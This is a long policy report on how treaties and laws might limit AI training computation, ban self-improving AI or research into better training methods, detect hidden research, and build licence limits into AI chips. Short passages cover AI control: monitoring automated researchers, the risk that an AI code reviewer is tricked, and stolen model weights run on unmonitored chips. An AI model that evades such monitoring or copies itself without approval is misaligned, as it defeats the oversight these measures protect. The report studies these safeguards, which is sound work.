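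The treaty draft requires approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which is meant to help with this. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical agency test models trained in this band and compare their capabilities with the computation they used. Suppose one model needs 8 × 10^23 FLOP to reach a certain score, and a year later another reaches it with 2 × 10^23. Methods or data have improved fourfold in that year, and at that rate a margin of 100 will last 3.3 years rather than 4.2. The agency can then propose lowering the limits or the size below which clusters need no monitoring.

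This would be easier than detecting danger, since testers wouldn't have to know which score is dangerous, only whether models are reaching the same score with less computation. They would still need tests that models can't cheat on and that won't become too easy for them. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who propose a similar use of tests, think a substantial safety margin will be necessary until the science of testing improves.

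A more serious problem is that the band may contain the wrong models. Developers in it can use only permitted techniques, so their models won't show what a new, forbidden method can do. Someone who found such a method would have strong reason to use it in a smaller run or at a hidden site. Monitoring the models in the band would mostly reveal improvements in data and in techniques the agency already knew about, so finding no progress would be weak evidence that the margin was intact.

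To better estimate what a covert project might achieve, the agency could let a small internal team look for more efficient methods. But the team would be producing the knowledge that the treaty is meant to suppress, and a single leak could use up the safety margin.

Overseers also have to act on what they learn. Miotti proposed that governments review the limits at least once a year. If progress is threefold a year, a 100-fold margin would shrink to about 33-fold between annual reviews, but if progress is 60-fold, it would shrink to less than twofold. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to have the power to change limits quickly, and point out that the European Commission can update the AI Act's thresholds without a full vote of Parliament. If overseers take a year to notice an improvement and lower the limit, each new limit needs a margin of at least threefold at the slower rate and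 60-fold at the faster one.

The limit can't keep falling forever. If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP today, threefold yearly progress would lower the danger point to 10^22 in 8.4 years, and 60-fold progress would do so in 2.2. Someone with 16 H100s could then reach it in about a week without asking for approval. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which recommends controlling only specialised AI chips, warns that people will increasingly be able to achieve risky capabilities with hardware outside those controls. Scher and colleagues expect consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too if methods kept improving. They doubt governments could monitor everyone's computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

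## Deciding which research to prohibit

Officials can't lower a computation limit forever, so a plan that has to last for decades also needs to slow the search for better methods. One way is a research ban, which prohibits a whole line of research, whether or not anyone has shown that a particular project is dangerous.

A plan that prohibits only the result, such as any system above a certain level of ability, could act too late, because developers may not recognise a forbidden system until it exists. Inspectors can seize illegal chips, but nobody can make developers forget a published method. If a researcher publishes a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, any limit based on the old requirement becomes ten times too high. A research ban applies before anyone knows whether the work will succeed, so it also stops a lot of work that would never have led to anything dangerous.

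### Why a computation limit needs a research ban

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They include it in their treaty anyway, because developers can improve AI with more computation or better methods, and a treaty that limited only computation would leave developers free to improve their methods. Scher and colleagues describe three ways continued research could defeat the treaty.

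The first is steady progress. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so does the number of chips needed, and inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. After two years, two H100s could do roughly what 16 do today.

The second is a sudden advance, such as another invention as important as the transformer or a method that makes much better use of inference, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

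The third is that someone finds a way to build powerful AI without deep learning, the method of training large neural networks used for today's leading models. Scher and colleagues think other approaches would probably need far less computation, so a computation limit designed for deep learning wouldn't stop them. They point out that people learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests much more efficient methods exist.

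The third reason is more speculative than the other two. Researchers have measured steady progress over many years and have seen at least one sudden advance, but no alternative to deep learning has come close to matching it in general ability. The treaty draft would restrict other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, only if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, so someone would first have to notice that an obscure field had become promising. The sister draft's *Article VIII* avoids this problem by restricting research into every approach beyond machine learning from the start, but it would also restrict many academics whose work poses no danger.

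### Bans on superintelligence

The best-known proposal for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. More than 70,000 people have signed it. In the institute's own polling, 64% supported the idea and 5% supported the status quo, as Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

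The conditions for lifting the ban suit a plan that can't rely on people recognising danger, because the ban stays in place while scientists disagree. The ban itself is less suitable because it forbids a result, and a developer can't tell from the statement whether next month's training run would produce that result.

By early September 2026, there were bills to ban superintelligence in both Britain and the United States, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another American bill. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry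 out the disempowerment of humanity.

The first part of this definition sets a much lower bar than superiority at all cognitive tasks. A prosecutor might argue that a chatbot with excellent exam results in 50 subjects already meets it, and a defence lawyer could list just as many things the chatbot does badly. The second part requires someone to recognise an ability that no system could safely demonstrate in full during a test. The bill would also create a federal agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The agency could do this only after somebody had built one, and it would have to recognise the system while people could still destroy it.

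Other parts of the bill depend less on detection. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would forbid training or modifying systems above 10^25 operations until the new agency had staff and safety rules. It would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. In November, both versions were still in committee. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

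### Bans on self-improvement

Other proposals target recursive self-improvement, because it could turn a modest system into a dangerous one faster than people could respond. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain compares it to a family tree in which people ask an AI to create a better AI, then ask that "child" to create its own, and so on. Each generation might also revise what counts as better, so later ones could be quite different from the first.

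AI systems already help people build other AI systems, so a ban has to specify how much help is too much. Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, which the Gazette quotes, covers only a system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a system that improves its own architecture, training or code and uses the improved version to improve itself again. The institute believes this is already emerging inside AI companies.

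The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists from China and the West. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written in Beijing, proposes that AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. The rule also covers AI systems creating others that are about as capable as themselves or more so. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically.

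Human approval could become a formality. If an AI system designs its successor and a tired manager clicks "approve", the requirement for approval has been met, and arguably the one for assistance too. The red line also concerns what a system is able to do, so someone has to detect that ability. The scientists partly address this by requiring developers to demonstrate that their systems won't cross the line.

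*A Narrow Path* proposes the stricter rule that AIs should not improve other AIs. The rule applies to what Miotti and colleagues call "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code. They say this leaves most ordinary software unaffected. A reader replied that all neural networks are found systems, so the rule would still cover nearly every useful AI, including ChatGPT. The plan lets AI systems give trivial help with coding but not play a major role in improving other AIs. The blogger starship006 (2024) doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between major and minor roles.

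Current practice has probably already crossed the stricter line. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* cites both as evidence that self-improvement is no longer just theoretical.

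Both companies are reporting on themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. OpenAI's date is only a target, and Zittrain says anyone with a firm timetable seems to him "deluded or selling something". But METR independently found that AI systems caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, so the 26% is hard to dismiss as marketing.

A ban imposed now would affect Anthropic differently depending on its definition. A ban on fully autonomous self-improvement would change nothing, because Claude still works under human supervision. The IDAIS red line might not change anything either, if that supervision counts as approval and assistance. *A Narrow Path* would force Anthropic to reorganise how it works, because Claude leads a quarter of the company's research, which would almost certainly count as playing a major role in it.

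### Bans on better methods

Article VIII of the treaty draft doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine does the research. Scher and colleagues restrict four kinds of work:

- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would bring it significantly closer to superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation needed
- ways to train AI across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or to evade the computation limits
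- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The last three mainly protect inspections. Chips that do more work with less electricity, for example, would make a secret data centre harder to find, because investigators can look for unusual power use.

A research division within the treaty's technical agency would classify restricted research as either prohibited or controlled. Countries would have to prevent all prohibited research, while controlled research could continue under monitoring. Countries also couldn't fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. The ban would cover a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

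The article explicitly permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, if it doesn't advance general abilities. The sister draft has no such exception. It restricts any change to the methods used to create frontier models that would make the models even slightly more capable or efficient.

### Four hard cases

With a good definition, researchers should know before they begin whether they need permission. The table applies three of the definitions to four ordinary research projects. A ban only on superintelligence would permit all four.

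| Project | IDAIS red line | *A Narrow Path* | Article VIII of the treaty draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant that speeds up AI engineers | Allowed if people approve and help | Depends on whether its role is major | Depends on what the engineers are developing |
| An automated search over training settings | Allowed if people start it and approve the result | Depends on whether the search uses a trained model | Depends on how much the result improves training |
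| A more efficient method for medical imaging | Allowed | Allowed if people develop it | Allowed unless it also advances general AI |
| A finding about a model's internals that also improves training | Allowed | Allowed if people make the discovery | Depends on how much it improves training |

An engineer might use the same coding assistant to correct a spelling mistake and to redesign a training method. Under *A Narrow Path*, someone has to judge how much each suggestion contributed. Article VIII avoids this problem because it restricts research into much better training methods even if the engineer writes all the code without an assistant.

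Developers often automate the search for good training settings, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each mistake, by using a program that tries hundreds of them and keeps the best. *A Narrow Path* would permit this if people wrote the program, because a simple program written by people isn't a found system. If a language model proposed the settings, the rule would probably forbid the search, although the resulting settings might be the same.

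Article VIII has a different problem here, because nobody knows before the search whether it will save 2% of the computation or 90%. Small savings also compound. Twenty improvements that each make training 5% more efficient together make it about 2.65 times as efficient (1.05^20), which is roughly 11 months of progress at the threefold yearly rate.

In 2015, researchers in Germany published the U-Net, a neural network design for finding structures in medical images. Other developers later used it in some of the best-known AI image generators. An official who approved the original project as a medical application would have understood its purpose but failed to predict this use. Image generators aren't superintelligent, but a method that lets a network learn from fewer scans might also let a general model learn from less text.

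Suppose a safety researcher studying how a model stores facts discovers that half of its layers do almost nothing. Other developers could use this finding to train similar models more cheaply. Something similar has already happened. The designers of H3, a 2022 language-model architecture, tested their ideas on a task that researchers had used to explain the inner workings of transformers. The treaty draft would have countries set up a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. That might keep a finding from spreading, but researchers who expect to lose the right to publish have less reason to study a model's internals.

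It would be better to define restricted work by what researchers do than by how much they achieve. A rule could, for example, require approval for any experiment that compares ways of training general-purpose models, even if the expected gain is tiny. Researchers would then know in advance whether the rule applied, and a series of small improvements couldn't go unreviewed. The controlled class could include work on models' internals, which would then continue under supervision. Such a rule would cover many more projects than one based on results, so the research division would need enough staff to answer requests quickly.

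### What research bans would cost

Scher and colleagues hope their restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, even if they had to be fairly broad within it. This seems optimistic for chips. They note that some manufacturing processes for AI chips also produce smartphone chips. A ban on advances in those processes could hold back ordinary electronics, unless officials found a way to separate the two uses. Permitted uses of AI would also need more electricity than they would with more efficient chips.

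A strict ban on self-improvement would also hurt safety research. Some companies hope to use AI systems to work out how to keep more capable AI under control, and the ban could prevent this. Scher and colleagues argue against relying on this approach, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may already be dangerous. That is a good reason not to rely entirely on automated safety research, but it doesn't show that the research would be useless. A planner could allow it in the controlled class and keep its results away from anyone training new models.

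Bans also give an advantage to people who ignore them. Amodei, for example, says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. As with licensing, this is a stronger objection to a ban in one country than to a treaty, provided that inspectors can find people who break the treaty.

Even a partial restriction can shift power. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard complains that Anthropic lets itself use its best model for frontier research while restricting others. He argues that a company sincerely trying to slow self-improvement would stop using its own leading model for such research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then, he says, by definition not advance. But rivals could use the model to overtake the company and push the frontier forward themselves. Howard opposes slowing self-improvement and would rather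 make it open to everyone. His complaint about power is still fair, and planners should avoid exemptions that only the current leader can use.

### Secrecy and free inquiry

The United States already restricts one kind of knowledge by default. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even someone who has never worked for the government, unless officials decide that publishing it is safe. This "born secret" doctrine resembles default-deny licensing because the restriction applies without anyone having to recognise that a particular idea is dangerous.

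In 1979, the courts nearly tested the doctrine in full. *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had written from interviews and unclassified sources. The government sued, and a federal judge blocked publication for about six months. Then a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case as moot, and the magazine published the article. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech.

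The case is a warning for anyone planning to ban AI research, because a court may order secrecy for a while, but one publication elsewhere can make the order pointless. AI knowledge is also much more widespread than knowledge of bomb design was in 1979, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge makes it harder to restrict. Their ban on teaching and publishing prohibited research would apply to universities, which have never treated the study of learning algorithms as secret. The research division could also change the definition of restricted work, so a student's thesis might become illegal partway through. Planners could reduce this danger by protecting work that was legal when it began, unless officials showed a specific reason to stop it.

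Scientists have sometimes accepted narrower limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, which ruled out experiments such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Nobody had to stop studying genetics as a whole, and biologists could tell before starting an experiment whether it was prohibited. It is harder to judge whether an algorithm will bring superintelligence closer.

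### Slowing down instead

Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, like *Pacing the Frontier* from July, asks for slower progress rather than a ban. In November he proposed legislation that might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar replied that the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

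Suppose a company needs six months to develop each model and can't begin without help from the previous one. A 90-day wait extends the cycle to about nine months, so ten generations take seven and a half years instead of five. If AI later reduced development to one month, the wait would quadruple the cycle to four months. However fast the research became, a company could complete no more than about four generations a year. But the wait doesn't limit how much more capable each generation can be, and it ends even if nobody understands the latest model. In practice, companies would also keep working with older models during the wait, which would weaken the limit.

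Other proposals are milder still. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes 23 ideas from the think tank IFP for managing automated AI research. They include shifting computing power and talent from building more capable models to new applications, and speeding up research that makes automation safer. Such measures could be useful even if the danger turns out to be small, but they leave companies free to pursue AI self-improvement.

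In September, Representative Ro Khanna announced a stronger measure, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The day before, in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute had called for pressure on companies to limit self-improvement immediately. Whether a temporary ban like Khanna's protects against undetected danger depends on how it ends. If it ends once an agency has published some rules, it only delays the research for an unknown time. Requiring developers to show first that the safeguards work on the systems they want to build would let the ban continue for as long as that remains unknown.

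## Whether a research ban holds when breaches are hard to see

A research ban that stays in place until developers show their safeguards work could last for decades, and nobody can watch every researcher for that long. Most researchers would stop even if inspectors never found anyone, because the work would be illegal and nobody would fund or publish it. Some would carry on in secret, and inspectors would have to find them to stop them.

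### What a ban achieves without catching anyone

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminalising frontier AI research worldwide would cut total effort to about 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. Investors would leave, and most researchers would rather keep a legal job. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries start by restricting funding and publication, which are easier to observe than private experiments.

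Even a partial fall in research effort could make a computation limit last much longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses a common economic model in which progress is proportional to L^λ, where L is research effort. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1, so halving the effort cuts progress by less than half. At the threefold yearly rate, a hundredfold margin lasts 4.2 years, or roughly 4.2 / s^λ years if effort falls to a share s of its old level.

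| Effort that remains | Life of the margin if λ = 1 | Life of the margin if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 years | 13 years |
| 1% | about 420 years | 42 years |

The values of λ are only illustrative, so 420 years is not a reliable figure for planning. The calculation leaves out sudden advances and assumes that the people who continue the research despite the ban are no better than average. If they include a well-funded government team, progress could be much faster. But even 13 years is three times as long as the margin would last without a ban.

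### How many chips a new method needs

Inspectors could catch secret researchers more easily if research needed a lot of chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original papers to estimate how much computation the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. About half of the innovations needed no more than eight H100-equivalents. Nine needed almost no computation, in many cases because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and could be tested without training a whole model.

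Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. A single H100 running at full speed could do that much computation in about 11 hours. The draft treaty allows up to 16 H100-equivalents to go unmonitored, so a researcher could develop about half of the innovations Barnett studied on chips that inspectors would have no reason to visit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips.

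These figures may be too low, because Barnett had to leave out unpublished failures, many later tests at larger scale, and methods that companies keep secret. But researchers with few chips might use them more carefully or look for different methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for a similar Llama model on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

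The amount of hardware used to develop new methods has also roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and a secret cluster of that size would be much easier to find.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give inspectors more reason for hope in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, and compared how much computation each needed to reach the same performance. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. They extrapolate that the advantage had grown to about 350 times at the scale of 2023.

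One study attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. The benefits of both depend on scale. In very small training runs of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, compared with about 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023. This suggests that a researcher with few chips might discard a very good idea because it looks unremarkable in a small test. However, the largest models in the study's experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the analysis leaves out innovations since 2023.

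If Barnett's figures are the better guide, inspectors can't expect to catch people discovering new methods and will have to look for large-scale use of them. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, limits on chips also slow discovery, because researchers working in secret can't tell which ideas are worth pursuing without enough chips to test them.

Both could be right about different discoveries. Eight chips were enough to invent the transformer, although most of its value appeared at larger scales. Researchers got the earlier rule for balancing model size and training data wrong partly because they studied small models. Small hidden clusters are also becoming more useful. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as their 2023 scale, which 16 H100s could reach in about nine days at full speed. A secret group could therefore test a few ideas at that scale, though probably not hundreds.

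### Watching researchers

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a covert state project, an established company that usually obeys the law, and academics or other small groups with few resources. He lists 28 mechanisms for dealing with them, grouped by four aims: finding covert projects, monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, checking what declared chips are doing, and keeping dangerous models, methods and data from spreading.

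Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would add asylum for informants and their families, and cancel any contract that forbids them to speak.

Rewards for reporting breaches work best against large projects. Suppose each member of a project has an independent 1% chance per year of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports a project with n members in t years is 0.99^(n × t). A project with 100 people has about a 5% chance of going unreported for three years, while a project with five people has an 86% chance.

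Inspectors could also interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could interview all of them once a year by seeing 20 per working day. Researchers who have broken the ban may lie, and there is little evidence that polygraphs can reliably detect lies.

Under the treaty, inspectors would also track where such researchers work, because a sudden disappearance can be a sign of secret research. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Under a research ban, everybody would stop publishing, so inspectors would need to know what each researcher was doing instead.

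Inspectors could work permanently on site at declared companies, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. AI systems could help them by reading all of each company's code and reporting only suspected breaches, which would protect the company's other secrets. The inspectors would still have to check that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the AI reviewer. A company that runs a second, undeclared laboratory would defeat both measures unless someone reported it.

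Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence agencies to notice most large secret efforts, but they admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware, perhaps working on an alternative to deep learning, would be harder to find.

### When a penalty deters

If detection is unlikely, a government can try to compensate with harsher penalties. Someone who weighs only costs and benefits will obey a rule if

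p × F > G

where p is the probability of detection, F is the cost of the penalty to the violator and G is the gain from breaking the rule. If p is 5%, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the gain.

If a breach has a 5% chance of being detected, penalties may still deter an individual. A researcher who would gain $500,000 would have to face a penalty that feels worse than losing $10 million, and a long prison sentence might be enough. A company that expects to gain $10 billion would have to face a penalty of more than $200 billion. If the company is worth only $50 billion, no fine can be large enough unless the chance of detection is above 20%. Prison sentences for managers could help, because managers risk their own freedom for only a share of the company's gain.

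Long projects are easier to deter. A 5% chance of detection each year adds up to about 40% over ten years, so the penalty needs to be only about 2.5 times the gain. Money spent on detection may also deter more than the formula suggests. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of crime research, which Scher cites, found much more consistent evidence for the deterrent effect of likely punishment than for that of severe punishment.

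The threat of sanctions fails to deter a state that expects a decisive advantage from breaking the ban. Suppose its leaders value being first to superintelligence at 100 units and count the worst sanctions they could face as a loss of 10. Even certain detection wouldn't deter them if they could still finish the project. Success might also make them too powerful for anyone to punish.

Other states would have to be able to stop the project, not just punish it. The leaders then lose the gain if someone detects the project in time, and the condition becomes

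p × F > (1 − p) × G

With the same numbers, p has to be above about 91%. No research ban is likely to give that much certainty about a small secret team. A state is easier to deter if its leaders believe nobody could control a superintelligence, because they would then expect to gain little from building one. The treaty draft relies on its leading members being very worried about superintelligence.

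### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention is a good test of a ban without effective detection. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, forbids countries to develop or stockpile biological weapons but gives no one a right to inspect suspected sites. The United States had already renounced its offensive programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing the treaty.

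Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, describes how the Soviet Union hid weapons research behind civilian biotechnology. In 1973 and 1974, its leaders set up the organisation later called Biopreparat to do this research. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at its 52 sites. At its height, Biopreparat probably employed at least 50,000 people, and the Ministry of Defence perhaps another 15,000 at its own sites.

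Western governments had closed intelligence desks and moved or retired many of their experts. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, but a senior British official still considered the threat "nebulous". Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected in 1989. British and American specialists first visited in January 1991, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

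A staff of 65,000 would have put in about a million person-years over the 16 years before Pasechnik defected. The real total was smaller because the programme grew gradually, but each worker's chance of exposing it was clearly far below the 1% a year in the example above. Soviet citizens couldn't easily leave the country, so an offer of asylum would have helped few of them. Planners should therefore be careful about applying the record of American financial whistleblowers to a secret project in a police state.

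The Soviet leaders also doubted that the United States had stopped its biological weapons work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, American officials may have strengthened this doubt in the late 1960s by spreading false hints of a secret programme. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake". Inspections under an AI treaty therefore need to reassure rivals as well as catch cheats. A government that obeys the ban but keeps inspectors out may give others a reason to break it.

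Under the draft treaty, a country would have to open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving it. This would make it hard to remove a room full of chips, but it would leave plenty of time to delete code. The Executive Council would also have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections that the host can't refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

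Inspections can also fail to show that a programme has ended. In 1999, Davis reported that United Nations inspectors had no confidence that Iraq had given up biological weapons. After the American-led invasion in 2003, investigators found no stockpiles. A country would find it even harder to prove that none of its researchers was working on a forbidden algorithm.

### Bans that rest on professional norms

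Some bans have held with little inspection. In 1974, Paul Berg and other biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA. As far as anyone knows, scientists respected the pause until the following year, when the Asilomar conference produced guidelines for such experiments. The US National Institutes of Health then made similar rules a condition of its funding.

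This success didn't extend to secret military work. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) explains that the organisers deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union had started using recombinant DNA to develop weapons before the conference met.

Human reproductive cloning is another encouraging example. Scientists announced the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, Dolly the sheep, in 1997. Many countries banned human cloning, though the United States has no federal ban. The company Clonaid claimed in 2002 that it had cloned a baby but never provided evidence, and no human cloning has been confirmed since. Scientists in China have cloned monkeys, so technical difficulty is probably not the only reason. But norms don't stop everyone. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create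 gene-edited babies, and a court later sent him to prison.

The newest norm concerns mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They said nobody should create such bacteria unless strong evidence shows they would be safe, and asked funders not to support the work. Nobody yet knows how to make them, so the norm hasn't faced a serious test.

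| Forbidden work | Main gain from breaking the ban | Can someone get that gain in secret? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Military advantage | Yes | The Soviet Union broke the ban for years |
| Recombinant DNA during the pause | Scientific credit | No | No known breach by open researchers |
| Human reproductive cloning | Fame, or fees from parents | Fees perhaps, but not fame | No confirmed case |
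| Mirror bacteria | Scientific credit | No | Too early to judge |
| Better AI training methods | Cheaper or more capable models | Yes | No comparable ban yet |

These cases suggest that norms work best when people have to publish to benefit. An academic who keeps a better training method secret gets no credit for it, so social pressure and funding rules could stop much of the academic research on such methods. But a company or an army could use the method in its own models without telling anyone. Biologists mostly agreed that cloning a person would be wrong, while many AI researchers think their work does more good than harm. A research ban would therefore need a change in professional opinion as well as a law.

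### When AI systems do the research

Scher's estimate of how much research effort would remain under a ban may no longer hold if AI systems replace human researchers. If a ban cut the number of researchers to 5% of its previous level, but AI made each of them 20 times as productive, research could return to its old pace.

Automating AI research would also leave fewer witnesses to a breach. Scher points out that a secret project today usually needs both experts and chips, but once AI systems can do the research, it may need only chips. Five people might then supervise thousands of copies of a model, so an interviewer would have fewer people to question, and some of them might have no background in AI research.

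The number of chips could still limit what a hidden project achieves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. If they do, a small hidden cluster will become less useful over time.

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out when AI could keep speeding up its own progress without more human labour or training compute, a situation similar to that of a covert project that can't get more chips. They estimate that this would require each one-point rise on Epoch's index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is 9% per point, though it seems to be rising. This suggests that a hidden project couldn't yet sustain an acceleration on its own, but the 9% figure is uncertain and comes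 from the open AI industry.

Better models might also help a hidden project more than better chips would. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) repeated eight research tasks with OpenAI's Codex agent, using H100s instead of slower chips. The agent's papers were no better on average, and their score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The study attributed this to the agent's poor experiment design, which a newer model could improve without extra hardware.

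In other ways, automated researchers would be easier to control than human ones. Inspectors could record everything a model writes while it works on monitored chips, whereas doing the same to a person would seriously invade their privacy. Developers could train models to refuse forbidden research, and governments could allow data centres to run only approved models. Scher suggests that an agreement might also limit code to 5% of a new model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. Breaches of the score limit could go undetected, because testers can't yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

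These controls would work best if governments introduced them before capable research models spread. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such models may already exist inside companies, which makes protecting their weights urgent, because a thief could run a stolen copy on chips that nobody monitors.

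## How limits can be built into AI chips

A stolen model is much less useful to a thief whose chips need permission to keep working. Engineers could impose this requirement with a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature in or around an AI chip that reports or restricts what the chip can do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also includes features of network cards and switches in the term. Some mechanisms require new chips, while others need only new firmware, the low-level code that controls a device's hardware.

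Many mechanisms only report where a chip is or what it is doing. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Data centres can also log what their chips are doing. Software has recognised AI training from these logs with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an American bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require powerful chips to have security features, possibly including location checks, before export.

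Reports help only if someone reads them and acts in time. A preventive mechanism stops the chip, slows it down or limits its connections even if nobody is watching.

### Licences that run out

Under offline licensing, a chip stops after a set amount of use unless it receives a signed renewal. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can collect the renewal and carry it to the chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version that manufacturers could add through firmware:

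1. The regulator creates a small file that names one chip, gives the licence a number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the chip's basic time steps. It signs the file with a secret key.
2. When the chip starts, its firmware checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm signatures but can't create them.
3. The firmware checks that the licence is for this chip and has a higher number than any licence the chip has used before.
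4. The chip permanently records the number, so nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

This mechanism fails closed, meaning the restriction still applies when something goes wrong. If the regulator's office loses power, the chips eventually stop, whereas a mechanism that fails open would let them keep running.

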